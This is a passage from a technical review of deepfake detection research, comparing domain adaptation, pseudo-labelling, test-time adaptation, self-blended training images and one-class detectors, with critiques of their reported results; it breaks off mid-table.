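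A detector adapted to one new forgery can still miss others. On less compressed videos, a detector adapted from Deepfakes to Face2Face reached an AUC of 0.991 on Face2Face but only 0.662 on NeuralTextures and 0.647 on FaceSwap. When the unlabelled set included all three forgeries, AUC was at least 0.887 on each, so the unlabelled faces need to include the forgeries the detector will be used to detect.

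### What the unlabelled faces have to be like

Lv and colleagues suggest collecting target videos by searching for a word such as "DeepFake". The method doesn't need labels for which results are fake, or which faces in a fake video are altered, so it avoids the problem of bystanders in DFDC and WildDeepfake.

Their experiments test an easier case than such a search. The FaceForensics++ methods all alter the same videos, so the old and new fakes share people, lighting and cameras, and differ mainly in the forgery method. Faces from a social network would differ in all of these.

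The results were weaker when more than the forgery method changed. Adapting from FaceForensics++ to Celeb-DF gave an AUC of 0.902. PCL+I2G, a competing detector that trains on self-made fakes, got 0.900 without any faces from Celeb-DF, though it trained on uncompressed video. On StyleGAN faces, the adapted detector averaged only 0.602. In the 2024 version, a method that uses self-made fakes beat DomainForensics on the multi-person videos of FFIW10K. Lv and colleagues attribute this to FFIW10K's many faces in profile, which are rare in FaceForensics++.

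Adversarial training can also cause errors when the source and target contain different shares of fakes. If the adversarial loss gave source and target features the same distribution, the detector would flag the same share of faces in both. Suppose half of the source faces are fake and the detector flags that half. It would then flag half of the target faces too. If only 5% of the target faces are fake, at least 45 of every 50 flagged faces are real.

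To balance the classes in Celeb-DF, Lv and colleagues took 32 frames from each real training video and 4 from each fake one. This requires knowing which videos are fake, but Celeb-DF was supposed to be unlabelled here, and a developer with truly unlabelled videos couldn't sample them this way. The same sampling is harmless in ordinary training, where the labels are already available.

### An audio-visual student

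*Teacher-Student Structure for Domain Adaptation in Ensemble Audio-Visual Video Deepfake Detection* (Abolhasani, Ramezani and Rabiee, 2026) extends the idea to sound. Its detector has one network for the picture, one for the sound and one for the match between lips and speech. It classifies a clip as fake if any of them scores it above 0.5. The teacher trains on FakeAVCeleb, a collection of clips with altered faces, voices or both. The student then learns from a small number of old and new videos under the teacher's guidance.

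The student's AUC was higher than the teacher's by 4.09% on DFDC, 17.94% on DeepfakeTIMIT and 0.5% on PolyGlotFake. These gains vary so much that their average is a poor predictor of the gain on another dataset.

The new videos probably had labels. The student's losses reportedly include binary cross-entropy, which normally compares scores with labels. Abolhasani and colleagues also model their design partly on FReTAL, an older teacher-student method that, as Seraj and colleagues point out, needs labels for all its target data. The cross-entropy may have applied only to the old videos. If it also applied to the new ones, the gains show what a student can learn from a few labelled examples of a new forgery, which is an easier task than the one Lv and colleagues attempted.

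If labels are necessary, one per clip may not be enough, because the teacher trains with separate labels for the picture and the sound. The DFDC labels don't show which of the two Facebook altered.

### Adapting to test images as they arrive

A deployed detector may have access only to the images it must classify. Test-time adaptation updates the detector on each batch of these images, without labels or the original training data.

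The usual method is entropy minimisation, which makes each score more extreme. It pushes a score of 0.6 towards 1 and a score of 0.4 towards 0. This treats the detector's best guess as correct, so a fake that scored 0.4 is then scored as even more real. This is a form of confirmation bias, and it can lead the detector to give every image the same label.

Nguyen-Le, Tran and colleagues, in *Think Twice Before Adaptation*, presented an alternative called T2A at the IJCAI conference in 2025. It draws on *negative learning*, which trains a network on what an image is not. With two classes, "not real" simply means "fake". T2A treats each batch as follows:

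1. Give each image the label that its score suggests. Call the detector's confidence in that label c.
2. Flip the label at random with probability 1 − c. A label with 60% confidence flips 40% of the time, and one with 95% confidence flips 5% of the time.
3. Train on the resulting labels, with more weight on images the detector is unsure about.
4. Change only the layers that rescale features to suit each batch, and other weights whose gradients point in a similar direction.

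Random labels could easily derail training, so T2A divides the loss for the chosen label by the sum of the losses for both labels:

L = ℓ(chosen label) / [ ℓ(real) + ℓ(fake) ]

The values of L for "real" and "fake" always add up to 1, so the two labels push the score equally hard in opposite directions. Averaged over the random flips, the push is therefore c − (1 − c) = 2c − 1 times what it would be without flipping, which is 20% at 60% confidence and 90% at 95% confidence.

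So on average, T2A still trains the detector towards its best guess, in proportion to its confidence. The random flips sometimes train it towards the other answer. The loss also keeps a separate entropy minimisation term, which negative learning only moderates. When the detector confidently classifies a fake as real, training still pushes its prediction further towards real.

Nguyen-Le and colleagues trained Xception on FaceForensics++ and tested it on images that they had blurred, resized or changed in colour or contrast. TENT is a standard form of entropy minimisation. The table gives AUC:

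| Test images | No adaptation | TENT | T2A |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ | 0.852 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Celeb-DF, first version | 0.573 | 0.617 | 0.675 |
| Celeb-DF, second version | 0.612 | 0.633 | 0.643 |
| DFD | 0.557 | 0.641 | 0.644 |
| FaceShifter | 0.559 | 0.559 | 0.573 |
| DFDC preview | 0.655 | 0.699 | 0.732 |
| UADFV | 0.711 | 0.733 | 0.762 |

On FaceForensics++, where the forgeries are familiar and only the picture quality has changed, T2A does no better than TENT. On the six other collections, T2A raises the average AUC from 0.611 to 0.672, while TENT reaches 0.647. Negative learning therefore seems to help when the forgeries are unfamiliar and the detector's best guesses are least reliable. The adapted detector still performs poorly on most of the six collections.

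Adding T2A to four other detectors raised AUC in 21 of 24 tests on these collections. The worst failure was EfficientNet-B4 on the second version of Celeb-DF, where AUC fell from 0.549 to 0.435, which is worse than guessing. Average precision, another measure of ranking, rose in the same test, so one of the figures may be a misprint. A user with no labelled images could not notice such a fall.

### Good scores on old forgeries

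The natural safeguard is to test the detector on a trusted set after each update. If that set contains only old forgeries, the wrong detector can score higher. Each pair of rows below compares two detectors, with Deepfakes as the old forgery and Face2Face as the new one. The first four rows give F1 scores from Seraj and colleagues' experiments, and the last two give AUC from *DomainForensics*.

| Detector | Old forgery | New forgery |
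|---|---|---|
| FReTAL, 800 target labels | 0.994 | 0.513 |
| FReTAL, 2,400 target labels | 0.923 | 0.893 |
| Seraj and colleagues' full method, no target labels | 0.977 | 0.734 |
| Adversarial baseline, no target labels | 0.976 | 0.822 |
| DomainForensics network before adaptation | 0.993 | 0.580 |
| The same network after both stages | 0.964 | 0.921 |

In every pair, the detector that does better on the old forgery does much worse on the new one. A developer who tested only on the old forgery would have kept the 800-label version of FReTAL, which is barely better than chance on Face2Face, and would have undone the adaptation in DomainForensics.

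Testing on old fakes won't expose a teacher that labels everything correctly except the new forgery. It will expose broader failures, such as the one the entropy loss caused in DomainForensics, which damaged the detector on both forgeries and would have shown up in any test.

That requires the trusted set to contain the new forgery. In the simple student with two traces, adding a few correctly labelled new fakes makes the trusted loss depend on w, so the label "fake" gets a positive h and "real" a negative one. But someone has to recognise those fakes first. If the forgery fools annotators, they will put it in the trusted set as "real", and the feedback will then train the teacher to label it "real" too.

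## DPGNet: pseudo-labels for faces from unknown sources

DPGNet (Dual-Path Guidance Network) also learns from unlabelled faces, but it has no trusted set for testing its pseudo-labels. It uses a pseudo-label only if two checks agree and the detector is confident enough. Yang and colleagues presented it in *When Deepfakes Look Real*, which they later retitled *Leveraging Unlabeled Data from Unknown Sources via Dual-Path Guidance*. They argue that ordinary pseudo-labelling mostly selects easy faces, from which the detector learns little.

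### Text prompts as anchors

CLIP has one encoder for pictures and one for text, and they turn a picture and its caption into similar lists of numbers. DPGNet's first stage uses both encoders and the labelled faces of FaceForensics++:

1. The image encoder turns a face into features. Training changes only the encoder's normalisation layers, which rescale the features, so CLIP keeps most of what it already learned.
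2. A classifier turns the features into a score p and trains with cross-entropy. Real faces count double, because fakes outnumber them in FaceForensics++.
3. The text encoder turns two prompts, "real face photo" and "deep fake face photo", into two anchors. The prompts are trainable, so these words are only a starting point.
4. An alignment loss pulls each face's features towards the anchor of its class.

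For a fake face, the alignment loss is

L = −log [ exp(s_fake/T) / ( exp(s_fake/T) + exp(s_real/T) ) ]

where s_fake and s_real are the similarities between the face and the two anchors, and T is a constant. This has the same form as the contrastive loss used in filtering, with the two anchors in place of other faces. A further loss subtracts the similarity to the right anchor from the similarity to the wrong one, which pushes in the same direction.

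Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(s_fake/T) turns the alignment loss into −log σ((s_fake − s_real)/T). This is ordinary cross-entropy on a second score, so the anchors work as a second real-or-fake classifier on the same features. It is therefore unclear how much the words contribute. The natural comparison would be with two trainable anchors that don't come from text, but Yang and colleagues don't report it.

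### How an unlabelled face gets its label

The second stage adds the unlabelled faces:

1. The detector scores each unlabelled face. Its confidence is p or 1 − p, whichever is larger.
2. Faces with a confidence of at least 0.9 go into a library, which has a "real" part and a "fake" part.
3. For every unlabelled face, the program measures the distance from its features to those of the nearest face in the "fake" part. If the distance is above 0.5, the library's label is "real". Otherwise it is "fake".
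4. The program accepts a pseudo-label if the classifier and the library agree and the confidence reaches a threshold. The threshold starts at 0.85 and falls to 0.70 during training.
5. The detector trains on the accepted faces while it continues to train on FaceForensics++.

The paper's formula for step 4 has the inequality the wrong way round, so it would accept only faces *below* the threshold. The paper's explanation makes clear that the method is meant to accept easy faces first and harder ones later, an approach known as curriculum learning. The explanation also mentions distances to both parts of the library, but the formula uses only the "fake" part.

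Five invented faces show how the rule works:

| Face | Score | Distance to nearest library fake | Library's label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: clumsy fake | 0.95 | 0 | Fake | Accepted as fake at once |
| B: real | 0.12 | 0.8 | Real | Accepted as real at once |
| C: average fake | 0.75 | 0.4 | Fake | Accepted as fake later |
| D: fake with unusual traces | 0.78 | 0.7 | Real | Rejected |
| E: convincing fake | 0.11 | 0.7 | Real | Accepted as real at once |

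Lowering the threshold adds C, a correctly labelled fake that a strict threshold would have excluded, but it doesn't correct E's wrong label. The library can't correct that label either, because it treats any face far from the known fakes as real, and a new forgery may well be far from them. For the same reason, the library rejects D, which the classifier had labelled correctly.

The library is also a weaker check than it seems. Face A is itself in the "fake" part, so its distance to the nearest library fake is zero. The same is true of every face that the classifier labels fake with a confidence of at least 0.9, so they all pass the library check automatically. At the start of training, the library can reject only "fake" labels with a confidence between 0.85 and 0.9. Even there, both checks use the same features, so they will tend to make the same mistakes.

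DPGNet has one more component, which Yang and colleagues call cross-domain distillation. It mixes the features of a labelled face, z_s, with those of an unlabelled face, z_t, and penalises the distance between z_s and the mixture:

‖ z_s − (αz_s + (1 − α)z_t) ‖² = (1 − α)² ‖ z_s − z_t ‖²

Here α is a random number between 0 and 1, so the penalty averages one third of the squared distance between the two faces. The penalty is meant to help the detector adapt to new data without losing what it learned from the old data. As written, though, it can also pull a real face towards a fake one, because the formula doesn't require the two to belong to the same class.

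### Fixed and falling thresholds

A pseudo-label of "fake" on a face that scores 0.95 has a gap p − y of −0.05, so it barely changes the detector. At a score of 0.70, the gap is −0.30. Lowering the threshold therefore admits labels that have more effect, but more of them are wrong. Filters based on the loss can't separate the wrong labels from the right ones afterwards, because a wrong pseudo-label has the same loss as a right one with the same score.

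Developers had tried both fixed and changing thresholds on other images. *Semi-Supervised Facial Expression Recognition based on Dynamic Threshold and Negative Learning* (2026) describes a well-known method of each kind. FixMatch keeps one threshold throughout, which limits what the network can learn early in training. FlexMatch sets a separate threshold for each class and adjusts it as the network learns that class. Liu and colleagues use no threshold and train on the score itself, so a video frame that scores 0.7 gets a target of 0.7 instead of 1.

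Yang and colleagues tested fixed thresholds on two other detectors built on CLIP, Effort and ForensicsAdapter. They used two sets of unlabelled faces. One, UCDDP, has 18,000 images from both versions of Celeb-DF, DFDC, the DFDC preview and DFD. The other, UDF40, has images from six face-swapping methods in DF40. The figures are average AUC over frames:

| Training | ForensicsAdapter, five collections | Effort, five collections | ForensicsAdapter, DF40 | Effort, DF40 |
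|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ only | 0.896 | 0.875 | 0.890 | 0.892 |
| Plus pseudo-labels, threshold 0.9 | 0.888 | 0.888 | 0.902 | 0.898 |
| Plus pseudo-labels, threshold 0.8 | 0.894 | 0.888 | 0.902 | 0.901 |
| Plus pseudo-labels, threshold 0.7 | 0.883 | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.904 |

Plain pseudo-labelling helped Effort slightly in both tests but helped ForensicsAdapter only on DF40. ForensicsAdapter's worst result, an average AUC of 0.883 across five collections, is entirely due to DFD, where its AUC fell from 0.933 to 0.867. Its average on the other four collections stayed at 0.887.

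DPGNet scored 0.938 on the five collections and 0.967 on DF40. The 6.3% improvement reported in the paper's abstract is the difference between 0.967 and Effort's 0.904. Yang and colleagues suggest that fixed thresholds made little difference because so few unlabelled images were left after filtering, but DPGNet had the same images to choose from.

These results don't show that a falling threshold is better than a fixed one, because DPGNet, the only detector that used a falling threshold, also differs from the others in many other ways. CLIP without the text anchors allows a better comparison. Fixed thresholds didn't improve it in a preliminary test, whereas DPGNet's pseudo-labelling raised its AUC on the five collections from 0.871 to 0.903. This is some evidence for the new procedure, but the gain could come from the falling threshold, the library or both.

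Adversarial alignment did worse than no adaptation. DANN, the standard version, lowered the CLIP baseline's AUC from 0.872 to 0.846 on the five collections in UCDDP and from 0.857 to 0.838 on DF40. This is surprising because a similar loss gave DomainForensics most of its gain. One possible reason is that both unlabelled sets mix several forgery methods, while DomainForensics mostly adapted to one at a time. The variety of people and cameras in UCDDP may also have contributed, since the old and new fakes in the DomainForensics experiment came from the same videos. But it can't explain the drop on DF40, whose images resemble FaceForensics++ in everything but the forgery method.

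### How much of the gain comes from pseudo-labels

Yang and colleagues also tested DPGNet with some of its components removed:

| Text anchors | Pseudo-labels | Distillation | Five collections | DF40 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 0.871 | 0.857 | 0.864 |
| No | Yes | No | 0.903 | 0.924 | 0.914 |
| Yes | No | No | 0.926 | 0.950 | 0.938 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 0.934 | 0.958 | 0.946 |
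| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.938 | 0.967 | 0.953 |

The text anchors account for most of the improvement. They add 7.4 points to the average when used alone, while pseudo-labels alone add 5.0. Pseudo-labels add only 0.8 points when the detector already uses the anchors. The gains from the two components evidently overlap, and pseudo-labels help much less when the detector is already good.

Even the 0.8 points are uncertain, because the baseline's AUC on the five collections is 0.871, 0.872 or 0.876 in different tables. Differences of half a point may therefore not be meaningful. Repeated runs would show whether they are, but Yang and colleagues don't report any.

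The detector with text anchors alone may not have used the unlabelled faces at all. An unlabelled face needs a pseudo-label before the alignment loss can pull it towards an anchor, so by the paper's formulas, a detector with neither pseudo-labels nor distillation trains on FaceForensics++ alone. If Yang and colleagues ran the test this way, 0.938 is the result without unlabelled data, and the unlabelled faces add only 1.5 points. That gain would still be worth having, since it removes about a quarter of the remaining ranking errors, but most of DPGNet's advantage would come from a better way of training CLIP on labelled faces.

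Alternatively, this version may have kept a simpler form of pseudo-labelling and lacked only the library and the falling threshold. In that case the unlabelled faces could matter more, but the new procedure for selecting them would matter little.

The original collections have labels, so two further experiments were possible and would have helped. One is to count how many of the accepted pseudo-labels were correct. The other is to train the same network on the same 18,000 faces with their true labels, which would show how much accuracy is lost by using pseudo-labels.

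### Unlabelled faces from the test collections

DPGNet's results don't show how well it detects fakes from a source it has never seen. Yang and colleagues took the UCDDP images from the training sets of the same five collections whose test sets they used. DPGNet therefore trains, without labels, on images that share the test images' forgery methods, cameras and compression. The DF40 test has the same limitation, because its unlabelled faces come from the same six methods as the test faces. ForensicsAdapter and Effort did not have unlabelled faces from the test sources in the paper's main comparison, although they did in the tests with fixed thresholds.

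For DFD, some test images may have been among the unlabelled training images. *Transcending Forgery Specificity* (2024) notes that DFD has no official division into training and test sets, and follows the usual practice of testing on all of it. If Yang and colleagues did the same, they tested the detector on some of the images it had trained on. They refer to a DFD training set but don't describe how they made one. The detector also trains and tests on both versions of Celeb-DF, which could overlap because they have similar sources.

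This is still a stricter test than that of Huang and colleagues, who measured AUC on the same faces their detectors had adapted to. It is also a fair test for a platform that can collect unlabelled faces from the same stream of uploads it wants to check. For fakes from an unknown source, a better test would be to leave one collection out of the unlabelled set and test the detector on it. DomainForensics suggests the score would be lower, because a detector adapted to one new forgery did badly on two others.

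The number of unlabelled faces had a modest effect. These averages come from the results for the separate collections:

| Unlabelled images | Average AUC on the five collections |
|---|---|
| 6,000 | 0.920 |
| 12,000 | 0.927 |
| 18,000 | 0.938 |
| 24,000 | 0.936 |

Yang and colleagues give the figure for 6,000 images as 0.896 in their discussion, which doesn't match their table. Going from 6,000 to 18,000 images adds 1.8 points according to the table, rather than the 4.2 implied by the discussion. They used 18,000 images in the main experiment, the number that did best on the test sets, which is another reason the reported 0.938 may be slightly too high.

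None of this tests DPGNet on the "large-scale" social network data that motivates the paper. The unlabelled set is smaller than the labelled one, which has about 57,600 images if the 16 frames per video come from all 3,600 FaceForensics++ training videos. Far fewer of the faces on a social network would also be fake.

Suppose a detector confidently calls 60% of fakes and 3% of real faces "fake". Applied to 10,000 unlabelled faces, it produces these pseudo-labels:

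| Share of fakes | Correct "fake" labels | Wrong "fake" labels | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,000 | 150 | 5% |
| 5% | 300 | 285 | 49% |

When fakes are rare, almost half of the "fake" pseudo-labels are wrong, even though the detector is the same. The library could make this worse, because any real face that the classifier labels fake with at least 0.9 confidence enters the "fake" part, and other real faces that resemble it then also get the library label "fake".

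### The claim to be first

DomainForensics and the method of Seraj and colleagues had already used unlabelled faces effectively, so Yang and colleagues are wrong to call theirs the first method to do so.

Another predecessor, published by Zhou and colleagues in 2024, groups the unlabelled faces into clusters, matches the clusters to known forgery methods, and derives pseudo-labels from the matches. In Yang and colleagues' test, it raised the CLIP baseline from 0.872 to 0.878 on the five collections and from 0.857 to 0.877 on DF40. The method therefore benefited from unlabelled faces, though DPGNet did much better.

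Before DPGNet, *Towards Open-world Generalized Deepfake Detection* (Guo, Lu and colleagues, 2025) also used a small labelled set and a much larger unlabelled one, which is closer to the situation on a social network. The method moves the average features of the two sets together while spreading out the faces within each set. It then pulls each face towards its most similar neighbour, so that the classes don't blur together. This avoids pseudo-labels, but it relies on a face's nearest neighbour belonging to the same class. A forgery's nearest neighbour could be a real picture of the same person.

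DPGNet's combination of text anchors and pseudo-labels may well be new, and it scores higher than the other adaptation methods in its comparison. Huang and colleagues list it among several methods that adapt to unlabelled faces, and note that it still needs the original labelled data while it adapts.

### Grouping forgery methods that have no labels

DPGNet puts all fakes in one class, so it can't tell a new forgery method from familiar ones. *Contrastive Pseudo Learning for Open-World DeepFake Attribution* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses pseudo-labels to identify which method made each fake, even if that method is absent from the labelled set. Its main test has 12,000 labelled faces from eight forgery methods and 22,000 unlabelled faces from those eight and twelve others.

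Contrastive Pseudo Learning first groups similar faces. For each unlabelled face, it searches the batch for the most similar face twice, once comparing whole faces and once comparing them patch by patch. If both searches find the same face, training makes the pair's features more similar. Comparing patches matters because some forgeries alter only a small area, such as the mouth.

The method then assigns pseudo-labels without a threshold. It adds random noise to the class probabilities, so it sometimes picks the second or third most likely class, and multiplies the loss by the network's original probability for the class it picks. If the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, plain pseudo-labelling always picks the first class and gives it full weight. This method sometimes picks the second class and gives it a weight of 0.3. Sun and colleagues chose this because they found the second and third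 guesses were often right.

They compared several pseudo-labelling rules within the same system, which Yang and colleagues did not do. The figures are accuracy in grouping the unlabelled faces by forgery method:

| Pseudo-labelling rule | Twelve new methods | All methods |
|---|---|---|
| None, grouping only | 68.2% | 81.5% |
| Always take the likeliest class | 65.6% | 80.1% |
| Fixed threshold (FixMatch) | 67.2% | 80.8% |
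| Changing threshold (FlexMatch) | 66.2% | 80.5% |
| Changing threshold (FreeMatch) | 67.7% | 81.5% |
| Random choice weighted by probability | 71.9% | 83.7% |

On the new methods, every rule with a threshold, fixed or changing, did worse than using no pseudo-labels. Sun and colleagues think changing thresholds tend to leave out uncertain faces, which are often the new forgeries. A falling threshold like DPGNet's might do better, but these results are a reason to doubt that changing the threshold is enough.

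The comparison slightly disadvantages FixMatch and its successors, which normally also use consistency training. Sun and colleagues left out the altered copies this training needs because they considered such copies unsuitable for the task. *Unknown Aware AI-Generated Content Attribution* (2026) similarly warns that consistency training can do harm when the pictures are AI-generated.

Identifying the forgery method also helped to tell real faces from fakes. In a test with new forgery methods and real faces from a new collection, an ordinary real-or-fake classifier trained on the labelled faces had an AUC of 0.739. A classifier trained to name the forgery methods reached 0.765, and Contrastive Pseudo Learning, which also used the unlabelled faces, reached 0.860. When the real faces came from a familiar collection, the ordinary classifier scored 0.931 and Contrastive Pseudo Learning 0.999,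 even though the forgery methods were still new. Much of the difficulty seems to come from real faces in an unfamiliar collection, perhaps because a detector can learn to recognise a collection's cameras and compression instead of its forgeries.

The 71.9% accuracy comes from matching the network's groups to the true forgery methods in whichever way gives the highest score. On a social network, nobody would know the true methods, so someone would still have to examine each new group and decide whether its faces were fake. Zheng, Pu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Deepfake Attribution via Confidence-Aware Asymmetric Learning* that existing methods of this kind produce networks with skewed confidence, which makes pseudo-labels for new forgeries unreliable. They add that these methods assume the developer knows in advance how many new forgery types there are.

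## Avoiding weak labels: real faces, self-made fakes and small clean sets

A developer can also avoid doubtful labels. Recordings of real people are easy to find, a program can make fakes whose labels are certain, and FaceForensics++ already has nearly exact labels. A method for weak labels is only worth using if it beats detectors trained on these data.

### RealForensics: learning from real talking faces

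*Leveraging Real Talking Faces via Self-Supervision for Robust Forgery Detection* (Haliassos, Mira and colleagues, 2022) starts from the observation that forged faces often move or change expression unnaturally. Its detector, RealForensics, first learns how real faces and voices go together by training on LRW without using its labels. LRW is a set of 500,000 clips of people talking that other researchers had collected for lip-reading.

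The first stage has two students, one for the picture and one for the sound. Each has its own teacher, a running average of the student as in Mean Teacher. A training step goes as follows:

1. Take a clip of 25 frames with its sound.
2. Hide parts of the picture and sound from the students, but not from the teachers.
3. Each teacher turns its input into a list of numbers for every frame.
4. The picture student predicts the sound teacher's numbers, and the sound student predicts the picture teacher's.
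5. Update the students by gradient descent and the teachers by averaging.

The loss is

L = ½ ‖z_picture − p_sound‖² + ½ ‖z_sound − p_picture‖²

where z is a teacher's output and p is the prediction of the student named in the subscript. A student can predict only what picture and sound have in common, such as lip movements, emotion and some signs of who is speaking. The wallpaper behind the speaker has no effect on the voice, so learning to represent it doesn't lower the loss.

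The second stage uses no audio. The detector starts as a copy of the picture student and trains on real and fake videos. It classifies every video, and for the real ones it also predicts the picture teacher's output. The teacher's weights are now fixed, so the student's errors can't affect them, as they can when a teacher's weights are an average of the student's. RealForensics still needs labelled fakes, but it takes them from FaceForensics++, where the labels are not in doubt.

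The table gives each detector's AUC over whole videos after training on FaceForensics++. LipForensics is an earlier detector that first learns lip-reading from labelled clips, and FTCN looks for unnatural changes over time.

| Detector | Celeb-DF | DFDC | FaceShifter | DeeperForensics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealForensics' network alone | 0.694 | 0.681 | 0.879 | 0.893 | 0.787 |
| LipForensics | 0.824 | 0.735 | 0.971 | 0.976 | 0.877 |
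| FTCN | 0.869 | 0.740 | 0.988 | 0.988 | 0.896 |
| RealForensics | 0.869 | 0.759 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.905 |

These were the best results of their time. The near-perfect scores were on fakes made from FaceForensics++'s own real videos, so only the forgery method was new to the detector. On DFDC, where the people and cameras were also new, RealForensics did only a little better than competing detectors.

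Most of the gain came from the first stage. On FaceShifter and DeeperForensics, the network alone had an average accuracy of 82.6%. Starting from the picture student raised this to 95.1%, and adding the second stage's prediction task raised it to 97.1%. Haliassos and colleagues also tried adding the LRW clips to ordinary training as extra real examples, which helped much less. The benefit therefore comes mainly from what the network learns about talking faces, not from the larger number of real examples.

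RealForensics can't judge a single image, and Haliassos and colleagues warn that its mistakes are often confident ones.

### Self-blended images

Shiohara and Yamasaki's self-blended images, also from 2022, supply fakes with certain labels. The program needs only one real photograph:

1. Make two copies of the photograph.
2. Change one copy slightly, for example its colour, sharpness or position.
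3. Draw a soft-edged mask over the face.
4. Take the face from one copy and the surroundings from the other.

Each pixel of the result is Ma + (1 − M)b, where a and b are the pixel's values in the two copies and M is the mask, which falls from 1 inside the face to 0 outside it. If a is a brightness of 120 and b is 110, the pixel becomes 120 inside the face, 110 outside it and 115 halfway across the edge.

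The detector then trains on the original as "real" and the blend as "fake". Both show the same person in the same pose and lighting, so the detector can tell them apart only by the edge of the blended area and the slight mismatch across it. Qiao and colleagues use blended faces to find wrong labels, but here the blends replace the deepfakes altogether.

The method still depends on the "real" labels. If an annotator labels a forgery "real" by mistake and that forgery has a regular pixel pattern, the pattern appears in both the original, labelled "real", and the blend, labelled "fake". The detector then learns to ignore the pattern, although it may be the best evidence of that forgery method.

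Like other kinds of blending, this method suits face swaps better than wholly generated faces, which have no blended edge to find. In *μFlow*, Pontorno, Litrico and colleagues (2026) retrained it and tested it on wholly generated faces. Its AUC was 0.868 on faces from generative adversarial networks. It was 0.794 on faces from commercial diffusion models, which make a picture by removing noise step by step, and 0.732 on faces from open ones. Shiohara and Yamasaki report 0.932 for the swaps in Celeb-DF, though that figure is for whole videos.

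### Whether labelled deepfakes still help

Many developers who train on blended faces leave deepfakes out entirely, because adding them tends to make the detector worse on new collections. Cheng, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Leave Deepfake Data Behind in Training Deepfake Detector?*, asked whether this is necessary. They used self-blended faces together with cross-blended ones, in which the program pastes one real person's face onto another's. The last column is the average AUC over frames on both versions of Celeb-DF and the DFDC preview:

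| Fakes used in training | FaceForensics++ | Three other collections |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | 0.957 | 0.756 |
| Blended faces | 0.810 | 0.807 |
| Both, as one class | 0.935 | 0.781 |
| Both, in order | 0.959 | 0.855 |

"In order" means that the network also predicts three yes-or-no labels for each face: whether it has a blending edge, whether it mixes two identities, and whether it contains traces of a generator. The correct labels are 0, 0, 0 for a real face, 1, 0, 0 for a self-blended one, 1, 1, 0 for a cross-blended one and 1, 1, 1 for a deepfake. Training also mixes the features of neighbouring types in random proportions, and their labels in the same proportions, so that the features change gradually from real to deepfake. Without the loss on the three labels, the average fell to 0.809, about the same as with blended faces alone.

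Deepfakes are therefore worth keeping if the network learns how they differ from blends. This requires closely matched data, because each batch contains a real face, two blends and a deepfake that all correspond to the same video frame. The gain was also much smaller on the full DFDC data, where the ordered method scored 0.724, compared with 0.714 for self-blended faces alone.

The order doesn't fit wholly generated faces, which Cheng and colleagues exclude from their study. Such a face has generator traces but no blending edge, so its answers would be 0, 0, 1. Cheng and colleagues also expect that better deepfakes may one day be harder to detect than blends, in which case the order would not fit swaps either.

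### Two detectors of 2026 trained on real faces

A one-class detector learns what real faces look like and flags anything that differs too much. It needs no fakes for training, so it can't learn to rely on the traces of particular forgery methods.

μFlow is the purer example. It turns images into features with a standard image classifier that it never retrains, and builds its model of real faces in three steps:

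1. Average 500 real faces into one blurred picture, repeat this with many random selections, and fit a bell curve in many dimensions to the features of these averages.
2. Train a normalising flow, a network whose every step is reversible, to move the features of single real faces into that bell curve.
3. Set a cut-off that about 1% of the real training faces should exceed.

The score of a new face depends mainly on its squared distance from the centre of the curve, measured relative to the spread:

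d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here z is the face's position after the flow, μ is the centre and Σ describes the spread. In one dimension with a standard deviation of 2, a face 6 units from the centre has d² = 9.

Pontorno and colleagues trained on FFHQ, a set of 70,000 portraits, and tested on real faces from another collection and fakes from 19 generators. The figures are accuracies:

| Detector | Fakes in training | Adversarial networks | Commercial diffusion | Open diffusion |
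|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-blended images | Self-made | 84.3% | 75.2% | 74.0% |
| LAA-Net | Self-made | 86.0% | 83.2% | 79.9% |
| D³ | Generated, from other models | 90.4% | 95.8% | 91.7% |
| μFlow | None | 90.3% | 96.8% | 96.9% |

These are strong results on recent generators such as Flux and Midjourney, but the explanation for them is doubtful. When the target was a standard bell curve instead of the one from averaged faces, accuracy fell from 94.7% to 59.9%. In theory the choice should matter little, because the two curves differ only by a shift and a rescaling, which a flexible flow can learn by itself. μFlow's AUC is also almost identical to its accuracy in every column, which would happen if Pontorno and colleagues had computed AUC from yes-or-no decisions instead of scores. They didn't test face swaps or videos.

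Jiang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Only Train Once*, cover both swaps and generated faces with a detector called FADNet. They describe it as training only on authentic faces, but it also uses 10,000 pseudo-fakes, made by disturbing the frequencies, structure, colour or compression of real faces. For each face, the network gives an amount of evidence for "real" and for "fake", and its uncertainty is

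u = 2 / (2 + total evidence)

FADNet flags a face as fake if u is above 0.691, which means the total evidence is below about 0.9. This rule ignores which class the evidence supports, so a face with plenty of evidence for "fake" would pass as real. To avoid this, training pushes all evidence on the pseudo-fakes towards zero.

FADNet's average accuracy was 95.3% on the 40 methods in DF40 and 98.0% on ASFD, a set of generated Asian faces. It was 97.1% on FLUX.2, a recent generator on which the five other detectors scored 54.1% or less. On another generator, DeepFloyd IF, FADNet's accuracy was only 50.8%.

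The test has a serious weakness because all the real faces, in training and in testing, come from FFHQ, while many of the fakes in DF40 are video frames. A detector could do very well just by distinguishing FFHQ portraits from everything else. FADNet's accuracy is exactly 99.5% on more than a dozen DF40 methods, which is what one would expect if it caught every fake and got the same few portraits wrong each time. Testing it on real video frames would show whether it is detecting fakes or only recognising FFHQ portraits. Jiang and colleagues also chose the cut-off using labelled fakes from DF40, though not the ones in the test.

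### GenD: a small change to a large encoder

The strongest case for clean labels is GenD, the detector in *Deepfake Detection that Generalizes Across Benchmarks*. It retrains only the normalisation layers of a large pretrained image encoder, about 0.03% of the weights, along with a simple classifier. Unlike DPGNet, which adapts CLIP in much the same way, GenD uses no unlabelled faces. It trains on the 3,600 training videos of FaceForensics++ with cross-entropy and two further losses. One pulls together the features of faces with the same label, and the other spreads the features out.

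Retraining so few weights keeps the encoder from losing what it learned in pretraining. With CLIP as the encoder, a version of GenD reached a mean AUC of 0.921 on 13 other collections, compared with 0.761 when only a classifier on top of the unchanged encoder was trained and 0.579 when every weight was retrained.

The main test covers 14 collections from 2019 to 2025. GenD's developers chose their settings on labelled validation data from four of these collections. None of the validation videos were in the test, but the detector was still better prepared for those four. Splitting the published AUC figures shows how much this may matter:

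| Detector | Four collections used for validation | Other ten | All 14 |
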